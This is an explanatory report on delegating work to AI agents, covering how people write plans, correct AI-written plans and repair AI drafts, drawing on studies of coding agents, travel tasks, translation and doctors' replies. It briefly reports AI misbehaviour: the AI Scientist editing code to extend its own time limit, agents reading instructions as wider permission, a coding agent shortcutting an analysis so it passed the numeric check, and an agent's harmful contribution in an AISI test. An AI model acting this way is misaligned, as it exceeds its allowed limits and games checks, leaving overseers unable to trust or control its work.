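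In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (2007), Freedy, Weltman, Parasuraman and colleagues called this a partial validation on a relatively simple task. They wanted more realistic tests, partly because such interfaces might add to workload or slow down switching between tasks. The robots also had an advantage over today's language-model agents, because each play was software with a fixed meaning, whereas these agents work from ordinary sentences.

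### Why a plan never fixes everything

Miller gave a travel example in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005). An assistant who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one who has to be told which website to use, that a non-stop flight is preferable, and that the trip requires a car and a hotel. Even the longer instruction leaves out a departure time, a price limit and what to do if the non-stop flights are full. In *Trust and Delegation* (2014), Miller pointed out that instructions covering every contingency would amount to programming, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

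People get by with short instructions because they share a background of rules, conventions and priorities, which Miller calls a "backplane". His example is the Hail Mary, a long pass in American football for which many players run as far downfield as they can. The captain only has to name the play, although the players could carry it out in endless ways. The captain doesn't have to rule out shooting the opponents, which might work, because the players already know it's unacceptable. Language models have far more of this general background than the machines Miller was writing about. But they still lack specific facts, such as that a client's plant and head office are in different cities, unless someone provides them or the model finds them.

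An agent can fill a gap in its instructions wrongly in at least two ways. It can act on the wrong target, such as a hotel in Milan, or it can do more than the person asked, such as moving the engineer's Wednesday meeting to get a cheaper flight home. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, counts these two errors separately. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone meant.

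### One instruction, two agents

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what an agent does. An agent can misread the goal when it plans, and it can depart from the plan when it acts. Passi and Singh studied this gap in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

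In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's normal method was to work out both averages for each fly and then average across the flies. With three flies and invented speeds in millimetres per second, it looks like this:

| | Fly 1 | Fly 2 | Fly 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Light off | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
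| Difference | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose one agent uses all three flies and reports a difference of 4. Another uses only the fly with the most complete tracking data, having decided that it can represent the group. If that is fly 2, the second agent also reports 4, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell which method produced it. If the best-tracked fly in the next recording is fly 3, the second agent reports 6, which is 50% more than the true figure.

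The real agent did what the second one does here. The fly it chose happened to be close to the average, so its answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed its method, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The test of success was too weak because it covered only the final numbers, not the method. If the plan had also required each fly's averages, the shortcut would probably have been obvious. A person can easily add a similar check to many plans by requesting an intermediate result that would look different if the agent had skipped a step.

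Limits can fail too. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. They distinguish guidance, which tells an agent how to work, such as "Spend no more than £900", from configuration, which restricts what it can do, such as a payment card with £900 on it. The card's limit holds even if the agent misreads the plan.

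### Do agents follow written plans?

In software work, a person often plans by writing a specification of what the program must do. An agent then writes the code, and tests check it against the specification. Many projects also have a context file, a page of standing instructions for any agent that works on them. Voria and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check whether agents' changes to real projects complied with these instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never, depending on the kind of instruction and the agent. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will follow a particular instruction, and developers should test the ones they depend on.

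Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the repair. They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (share of steps done × share of steps in order × score for avoiding extra steps)^(1/3)

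An agent that finds and changes the code but never reproduces the bug or tests the repair does half the planned steps and has half of them in order. It adds no extra steps, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

All four models in the study fixed fewer bugs without a plan, even those that had followed the plan loosely. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four, which suggests that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it. On a harder set of bugs, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average.

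A plan with a missing step tended to do more harm than no plan. Two of the models reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan left out only that step than when they had no plan and relied on their training. They may have treated the omission as a sign that the step was unwanted. Someone who leaves out a step because it seems obvious could therefore get a worse result than someone who only describes the problem.

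Agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. When they followed the plan, they wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to pass it. The models were small or are now old, and many of DeepSeek-R1's runs failed because it sent badly formatted commands. The effects would probably differ in size for current agents, but it would be worth testing how leaving a step out of the plan affects them.

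### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can fill some gaps by asking about them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on real Upwork freelance jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client that had the full requirements. It then had to build the software without further help and pass every acceptance test. For two models, Li and colleagues also tested what happened when the agent got no answers and when it had the complete requirements from the start.

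| Share of tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Without answers, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash failed mainly because they lacked information, since they could complete most of the failed tasks when given a full specification. Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between their results without answers and with a full specification. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. Even with a full specification, Luna failed 25% of the tasks and Flash 29%, so a better plan alone would not have prevented every failure.

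These results probably overstate how much asking questions helps. The simulated client was always available, and a second model checked its replies for accuracy. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, and an agent that had already asked its questions and started building might have missed them.

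Li and colleagues also had each agent answer questions about the requirements, in a separate run so that the questions couldn't help it build the software. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its software passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When the description was wrong, the software passed 34% to 68% of the time. Asking an agent to explain the task before it starts is therefore a useful check, because a misunderstanding can still be corrected in one sentence. The check doesn't catch everything, as agents explained 6% to 8% of all requirements correctly but failed to implement them.

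Asking good questions is harder than it looks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives two criteria for a good question: the answer should affect whether the task succeeds, and the user should be able to provide it. A user who reports a fault in an app can say which button they pressed, but probably not which code handles it.

The benefit of asking also depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that getting the information they asked for would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, 8 when the background was unclear and only 3 when a constraint was unclear. If that holds more widely, constraints are what a person should be most careful to write into the plan rather than leave for the agent to ask about.

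### How much detail is worth writing?

Writing a detailed plan takes up some of the time that delegating was meant to save. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued over whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did "a little worse" with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Because the biologists were also testing what agents could do, they worried that a maximal prompt would give the agent the solution.

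As a rough rule, a detail is worth including if the expected loss from omitting it outweighs the effort of writing it. The expected loss is the chance that the agent guesses wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong guess would do. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agent buys a £200 non-refundable ticket that the engineer then can't use, leaving out "refundable only" costs £40 on average, while typing it takes two seconds. A preference for an aisle seat may not be worth a sentence. But people can apply this rule only to gaps they have thought of.

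Detailed instructions take less work when they can be reused. Someone has to define a play carefully, but only once, and operators can then call it with a few selections. A context file does the same for a software project, though an agent may ignore some of its lines. A company that sends engineers abroad every week could write "refundable fares, and confirm the site address with the client" once for everyone.

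### Does a planner need to know the subject or know programming?

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is the largest source of evidence on who directs an agent well. The study attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, and had a model rate each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. By this measure, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can state the exact reconciliation rules for a script and spot the case it gets wrong.

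Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above had them in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, the level at which users have a working knowledge of the subject.

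Expertise also helped when something went wrong. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those run by experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those run by novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Being a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate, 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that this may be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

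The evidence that subject knowledge helps people succeed is weaker than it looks from the number of sessions. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and users may look less expert when their session is going badly. Occupation is also an imperfect measure of programming knowledge, and people in non-programming jobs may bring Claude easier programming tasks. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. Still, the results fit the rest of the evidence, because someone who knows the subject can more easily write the missing requirement or notice that it is missing.

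### Can people keep planning well if they stop executing?

This arrangement arguably preserves human judgement better than the other two, because the person sets the standard before seeing any of the AI's work.

One objection to having AI execute the plan is that people learn what to put in a plan by doing the work. In the biology laboratory, one task combined a file with the speed of a fly's legs and a file showing when the fly was walking. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. A scientist who has made that mistake will mention it in the plan, but one who has only ever delegated the analysis may not know to do so.

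The Claude Code sessions support part of each position. The accountant could plan the work without ever having written Python, so people can plan work well without having done every part of it themselves. But the accountant did need to know how a reconciliation goes wrong, and most accountants learn that by doing reconciliations. If the next generation delegates those too, it is unclear how they would learn it. Experts also delegate more of the execution than novices do. Each expert prompt set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for novices. The people who currently plan best may therefore be getting less of the practice that taught them to plan.

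The study compared different people at roughly the same time, so it can't show whether anyone's planning got worse. Testing that would require experiments on learning. For now, having a person plan and an AI execute seems to make good use of judgement the person already has, but it's unclear whether people can develop that judgement this way. In the capture-the-flag trials, people did best when they could both delegate and take direct control. Those trials measured performance, not skill, but they are a reason to let planners do some of the work themselves, particularly the parts where they would struggle to say what a mistake looks like.

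## When an AI plans and a person corrects the plan, are the faults found?

People miss most of the faults in AI-written plans, and some of their corrections introduce errors into plans that were right. Reading a plan is much quicker than writing one, but the person has to find the mistakes and gaps in a document they did not write.

### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI agent to help with six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment or a booking. The plan was correct for three of the tasks and had a fault in the other three.

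About half the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, while the rest had to use it as it was. Separately, about half supervised the execution. They saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. Together, these conditions made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the outcome was correct. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan and, later, the execution. Trust counted as calibrated when a person trusted a plan or execution that was right or distrusted one that was wrong.

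| What the person did | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct outcomes | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither edited nor supervised | 3.8 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| Supervised execution only | 3.8 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| Edited the plan only | 3.6 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Edited and supervised | 3.7 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

The last column leaves out cases where someone's edits made the plan worse. Editing lowered the average quality of the plans by a small but statistically significant amount. The differences in correct outcomes could be due to chance.

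The figures for trust in the plan are worse than they look, because half the plans were faulty and a person who trusted every plan without reading it would score 50%. Participants who couldn't edit said they trusted correct and faulty plans equally often, 87% of the time. In one group, 97% trusted the television repair plan, although its last step matched none of the actions available to the agent. When the agent reached that step unsupervised, it booked the repair a second time.

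Inaction doesn't explain this, since 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors stepped in at least once. Taking part in both stages was also more tiring, and people who edited plans were less confident in them.

### Where editing helped and where it did harm

The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Fault | Neither | Supervised only | Edited only | Both |
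|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in one main step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | A last step with no matching action | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None in the plan, but the agent chose the wrong route | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

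In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the agent took only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two solved the problem. Supervisors who couldn't edit the plan all failed, because they could change an action but not add one.

Only about one in nine editors completed the currency task. The plan listed both transactions in the right order, and a human assistant would have carried out both. To see the fault, participants had to remember from a tutorial that each main step produced only one action. The result therefore partly measures how well people understood an unusual piece of software.

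The alarm plan was already correct, so editing couldn't improve it. The success rate was about 92% among people who couldn't edit the plan and 78% among those who could. Some may have tried to correct things that only looked like mistakes. The user had made an unusual request for a 7:30 alarm every weekday morning, with Thursday's moved to 8:00 in the evening. The plan's first heading also read "every day", although the line below it specified Monday to Friday. Across all six tasks, people used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one, and deleting a step also removed all the details under it.

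For the trip to Japan, the plan correctly included a step where the agent would show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose. When nobody was supervising, the agent made the choice itself, often picking a route that didn't fit the request, and then booked hotels to match. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this because it already contained the right instruction. People who supervised the execution saw the chosen route before the agent acted on it, which raised success, but only from about 5% to 23%.

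He et al. conclude that supervising execution helps more consistently than editing plans. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from the trip task. On the other five tasks, people who only supervised execution did no better than people who did nothing.

### What a plan leaves out

A plan shows which steps the agent intends to take and in what order, so a reader can see that a hotel is missing or that the destination is wrong. The plan doesn't show what the agent will type into a form, which of twenty search results it will pick, or what it will do if a step fails.

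He et al. looked at 717 cases in which the agent had a perfect plan, and the outcome was still wrong in 235 of them. In just under half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an account number. In almost as many, it produced no usable action. It chose the wrong kind of action in fewer than 3% of the failures. A person who corrected every fault in every plan would therefore still have gotten a wrong outcome about a third of the time.

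Newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but their plans still leave choices open. The engineer travelling to Turin could correct every error in an itinerary and still end up with a hotel room for the wrong week.

Some people nevertheless use the plan as a record of what the agent did. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. When reviewing finished work, five of the 17 relied on the agent's plan as a faithful account of how it had worked. One who looked at the plan and the result said, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking a plan takes far less time than reading thousands of lines of code, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the habit as a practical response to having too much to review. But the plan shows what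 the agent meant to do, so the finished work still needs to be checked separately.

The same interviews give good reason for doubt. One developer described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere. Most participants rarely watched an agent while it worked, so they would probably have missed it departing from the plan. Five people out of 17 are too few to show how common the habit is, particularly when most of the sample came from one company.

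*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who tried to hold the agent to its plan by keeping the plan visible to it throughout execution, because they didn't expect the agent to retain it. One of them called agents "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

### The pull of the first plan

When people miss faults that are visible in the plan, one likely cause is anchoring, which also affects people who see an AI's answer before working out their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the biases that weaken oversight of agents. A plan may be an especially strong anchor because it settles many questions at once. An engineer who reads "fly to Milan, stay near the station, take a taxi to the client" may start checking whether the hotel is near the station instead of questioning the plan as a whole.

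Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy found in 1994 that flight planners in their experiments considered a narrower range of options after a computer proposed a route. A planner can correct the details of the proposed route well and still never think of a better one.

The faulty plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, which the researchers suspect made them convincing. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)" and realised only later that a couple needed changing. But no group in the experiment wrote its own plans from scratch, so the results can't show whether participants missed faults because they were anchored by the AI's plan, weren't paying attention, or didn't understand the software.

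Developers can influence a plan before it is settled. Some interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues told the agent which approach to take when several were possible, and questioned its choices, for example asking why it needed two classes (units of code) when one might do. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the central piece of code by hand and had the agent plan around it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers also listed what a feature was not meant to do, which gives a reader a list to check the plan against.

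Another method is to have several agents work on the plan and look for disagreements. *The Work Behind Delegation* reports that developers used these disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. A person can then concentrate on a few doubtful points, which is easier than checking all forty steps equally closely. Agreement proves much less, though one developer in the Microsoft interviews took it as a reason for confidence. If two agents take the client's address from the same outdated invoice, for example, they will both plan a trip to the wrong city.

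### Four ways to correct a plan

Once someone has found a fault, they still have to fix it without breaking anything else. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a program built to compare ways of doing this. It draws a plan as boxes, one for each subtask, with lines showing which later steps use each result. The trip examples below are not from the paper.

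| Way to correct the plan | For the Turin trip | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on the whole plan | "The meeting is in Turin" | The AI rewrites the entire plan |
| Comment on a part | Select the hotel step and ask for somewhere nearer the plant | The AI rewrites only that part |
| Edit a step directly | Replace "Milan" with "Turin" in the flight step | Only that text changes, with no AI involved |
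| Merge or split steps | Split "arrange travel" into a flight and a taxi | The person or the AI reorganises the steps and keeps their links to the rest |

If the engineer changes "Milan" by hand only in the flight step, the hotel and the taxi may still be in Milan. A comment on the whole plan should fix all three, but the AI might also change something that was already right.

Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily, tried AMBIPOM. Each answered eight questions by repairing and running a plan that could contain errors. For four questions, they could only comment on the whole plan or edit it directly. For the other four, they could also comment on part of the plan, merge and split.

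Participants got 37 of 52 final answers right with the basic tools and 33 of 52 with the full set. Their plans also scored slightly higher with the basic tools, at 2.90 out of 3 against 2.81. A difference of four answers among 13 people could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that more editing tools lead to better plans. The extra tools made editing feel less demanding. Tasks took just over eight minutes either way.

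Participants mostly used a comment to make a large change and then tidied up by hand. They worried about letting the AI rewrite everything, which one of them compared to "rolling a dice". Early in the study, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, they often inspected intermediate results, but as they tired they accepted results that merely looked plausible.

The worry about whole-plan rewrites may be exaggerated. In a separate test without human participants, He, Kim and colleagues damaged correct plans and gave a language model a comment saying how to repair each one. On the arithmetic problems, rewriting the whole plan led to the right answer 84% of the time. When the model rewrote only the selected part, the figure was 55% if it saw only that part and 66% if it could also see the rest of the plan. The gap was much wider when the plan lacked a step, with 86% for whole-plan rewrites and 13% for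 rewrites of a part, probably because a new step usually has to connect to several others. The whole-plan rewrites also left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average.

A comment on the whole plan therefore seems the best way to fix a missing step, while a wrong word in one step is safe to fix within that step. But this test gave the model a correct diagnosis every time, so it shows only how well a model can carry out a correction. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong.

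### Changing the plan while the work is under way

The participant who had not edited the default plans suggested instead a cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again. Some faults become obvious only after a step has produced a result, and at least two systems let people go back at that point.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists searching the research literature, in which an AI agent's plan appears in the scientist's own document as a list they can edit like any other text. Scientists can assign each step to themselves or to the agent, run one step at a time, correct its results and then change the steps that follow. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the agent proposes new ones.

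Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) handles web browsing, files and code. It asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows an editable plan and waits for the user to accept it. During execution, the user can pause the agent and take over its browser. If the system concludes that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks for approval again.

The version of Cocoa that Feng's team published in 2026 can replan after execution has begun, although Mozannar and colleagues describe Cocoa as unable to do so. Cocoa and Magentic-UI still differ in how they decide when to involve the user. Cocoa lets users choose in advance which steps to keep for themselves. Magentic-UI is set up to interrupt the user as little as possible, so it asks for help mainly when its agents have tried and failed.

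On the trip to Japan, the agent chose the wrong route without any sign of difficulty, so a system that asks for help only when it is stuck might have carried on. A Cocoa user could have kept the choice of route for themselves, but that works only if the user can predict which steps will need their judgement. Magentic-UI, by contrast, can respond to an obstacle that nobody foresaw, such as a sold-out product.

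In a laboratory study, 16 researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window, and about as easy to use, but no more useful. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. They gave almost every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, building arguments and deciding what was new about an idea.

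People clearly engage with plans when editing is this convenient. It is unclear whether they find more faults, because Feng and colleagues measured ratings and behaviour on open-ended research, where no plan was simply right or wrong. In the alarm task, participants also engaged with the plan, and doing so spoiled it.

### Is correction still worthwhile when the plans are better?

The agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. He, Kim and colleagues counted how often three models of different ages produced a bad plan for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 bad plans, including 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28, and GPT-5-mini produced 5.

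Editing becomes less useful as plans improve, because there are fewer faults to fix and more correct plans to spoil. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, editing rescued about 12% of attempts at the currency task. On the three tasks with correct plans, it lowered success by about 6 percentage points on average. If those rates applied to the 200 plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo, editing would rescue about 8 of the 67 bad plans and spoil about 8 of the 133 good ones, for no overall gain. With GPT-5-mini, it would rescue fewer than one and spoil about 12.

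This calculation is rough because it applies rates from one set of tasks to another, and because a newer agent might question a damaged plan that the old one would have carried out. Still, an editor who can't tell good plans from bad does more harm as the plans improve, unless they also learn to leave most of them unchanged.

A better model won't necessarily remove faults that arise because the user knows something the agent doesn't. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* knew no more about the user's wishes than the agent did, because both had read the same written request, but real users often know more. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an agent to buy a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it. The engineer who knows that the meeting is in Turin is in the same position.

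None of these experiments tested whether people catch faults of that kind. People might catch them much more often, because a wrong city contradicts something they already know, whereas spotting the currency fault required knowing how the software worked. If so, the engineer would do best to check the plan against the few facts that only they know, such as the place, the time and the budget, and to be cautious about rewording anything else.

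## When an AI drafts the work and a person repairs it, how many errors remain?

When researchers planted serious errors in AI drafts, professionals with no hints about where to look left in more than half of the errors. The finished work can still be as good as what a person would write alone, because people writing alone make mistakes too.

Suppose an AI's drafts contain 10 serious errors per 100 documents and the person repairing them catches 40%, so six remain. If the same person makes eight serious errors per 100 documents when writing from scratch, the repaired drafts are better, even though the person missed most of the AI's errors. If the drafts contained 20 errors, 12 would remain, and using the AI would have made the work worse. To tell whether the AI helps, we therefore need to know how many errors the drafts contain as well as what share the person catches. Any errors the person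 adds while editing also count toward the total.

Someone repairing a finished draft has less information than someone correcting a plan, because the AI has already made every choice and the person sees only the result. The best evidence on how well people repair drafts comes from translation, medicine and software, because researchers can count the errors in those fields.

### Correcting machine translation

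Translators were correcting machine translations long before language models could draft text. In this work, called post-editing, a translator reads the machine's translation beside the original and corrects it.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations. Six translators saw plain text, and the other 18 saw possible errors highlighted. The highlights came from earlier translators' edits for one group of six, from a program trained to detect errors for another, and from the translation model's uncertainty for the third.

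The translators who saw plain text corrected 44% of the planted errors. Some kinds were much harder to catch than others.

| Planted error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights (range of the three groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text added | 100% | 50–100% |
| A video game's title translated literally | 83% | 100% |
| "No" removed from "no significant differences" | 50% | 33–50% |
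| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 33–67% |
| Wrong acronym (four cases) | 0–17% | 17–58% |

Removing "no" from the translation of a medical abstract reversed its finding, and half the translators didn't correct the error, even though the English original was on the same screen.

Highlights raised the overall share of corrected errors to 60–63%. One set of highlights marked all 13 planted errors, but the translators who saw it still left 40% of them uncorrected. They had some reason to be sceptical of the highlights, which covered 12% to 20% of the text and often marked passages that were fine. Several translators found the highlights distracting. Each group had only six people, so the differences between rows are rough estimates.

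Other translators then counted the ordinary errors in a sample of the texts. Across both languages, post-editing without highlights reduced major errors from 94 to 43 and minor errors from 190 to 156. It removed about two-thirds of the major errors in Italian but about two-fifths in Dutch. Highlights had no consistent effect on these counts. In Italian, the number of remaining major errors ranged from 6 to 42 depending on the kind of highlight, though each figure is an average across three translators.

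Sarti and colleagues cite earlier research in which post-editing made translators more productive without lowering quality. Their experiment had no group that translated from scratch, so it can't show how much time post-editing saved. Faster translators in the experiment did not produce worse texts, which makes it less likely that people miss errors simply because they rush.

The quality of a machine's draft can also affect the quality of the corrected text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared several translation systems on specialised texts and found that translators tended to produce worse corrected texts when the machine output was worse. The weakest system did not have this effect on the study's other group, language technology experts, whose corrected texts scored higher on average.

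### Doctors' replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

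At least 65% of the doctors missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that logs whether doctors change the drafts would have counted those replies as reviewed.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

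All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. It was also a simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real patient could be harmed. Still, the task resembled ordinary work, and more than 100 health systems already use AI to help with patients' messages, according to Medical Economics.

### Code that passes its tests

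Code can pass automatic tests and still need a lot of repair, even though these tests make software look easier to check.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project's official version. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

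METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair a submission. The estimate was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the others. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the work, so repairing code that passed would take about a third as long as writing it, and repairing code that failed about 60% as long. METR calls these estimates very rough. The estimators had not written the original code, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

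In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

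Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or didn't fix the problem. Good changes rarely failed the tests. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed, they found a good one for only 1 of 27 problems. Failing a test is therefore strong evidence that code is wrong, and a much more reliable signal than passing.

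The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was from 2025, so the exact share of rejected changes is probably out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also warns that the benchmark behind the study is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions during training. The reason for the gap still applies, because tests check only what somebody thought to test.

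The 68% figure means that these maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human-written changes their projects had once accepted, so the count of remaining errors in software depends partly on the reviewer. Strict reviewers can also stop more serious problems than untidy code. In July 2026 a maintainer refused a harmful contribution from an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, although AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin between success and failure as narrow in several cases.

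### Why errors survive repair

Errors are hard to spot in fluent writing. A sentence that has lost its "no" reads as smoothly as the correct one. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, describes an orthodontic instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one system transcribed as at least ten minutes. The wording is normal, so only someone who knows the treatment or heard the conversation would notice the error.

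Errors that make the text read oddly are probably easier to catch. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers did far better than the doctors or translators did with planted errors, perhaps because a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. As AI drafts become more fluent, fewer errors will stand out in this way.

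Good drafts may also make people less attentive. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were fine. If so, people could catch a smaller share of errors when an AI makes fewer of them. In the opening example, if the AI made 5 errors instead of 10 but the detection rate fell from 40% to 20%, the number of errors remaining would fall by a third, from 6 to 4, rather than by half.

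Omissions are even harder to notice, because a reader can find one only by comparing the draft with its source or with their own idea of what it should contain. If an agent books the engineer's flight to Turin and its summary leaves out the fare conditions, nothing in the summary prompts the engineer to ask whether the ticket is refundable. Similarly, the reply about the child with ketoacidosis gave ordinary advice on stomach viruses but no indication that the child might be in danger, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission.

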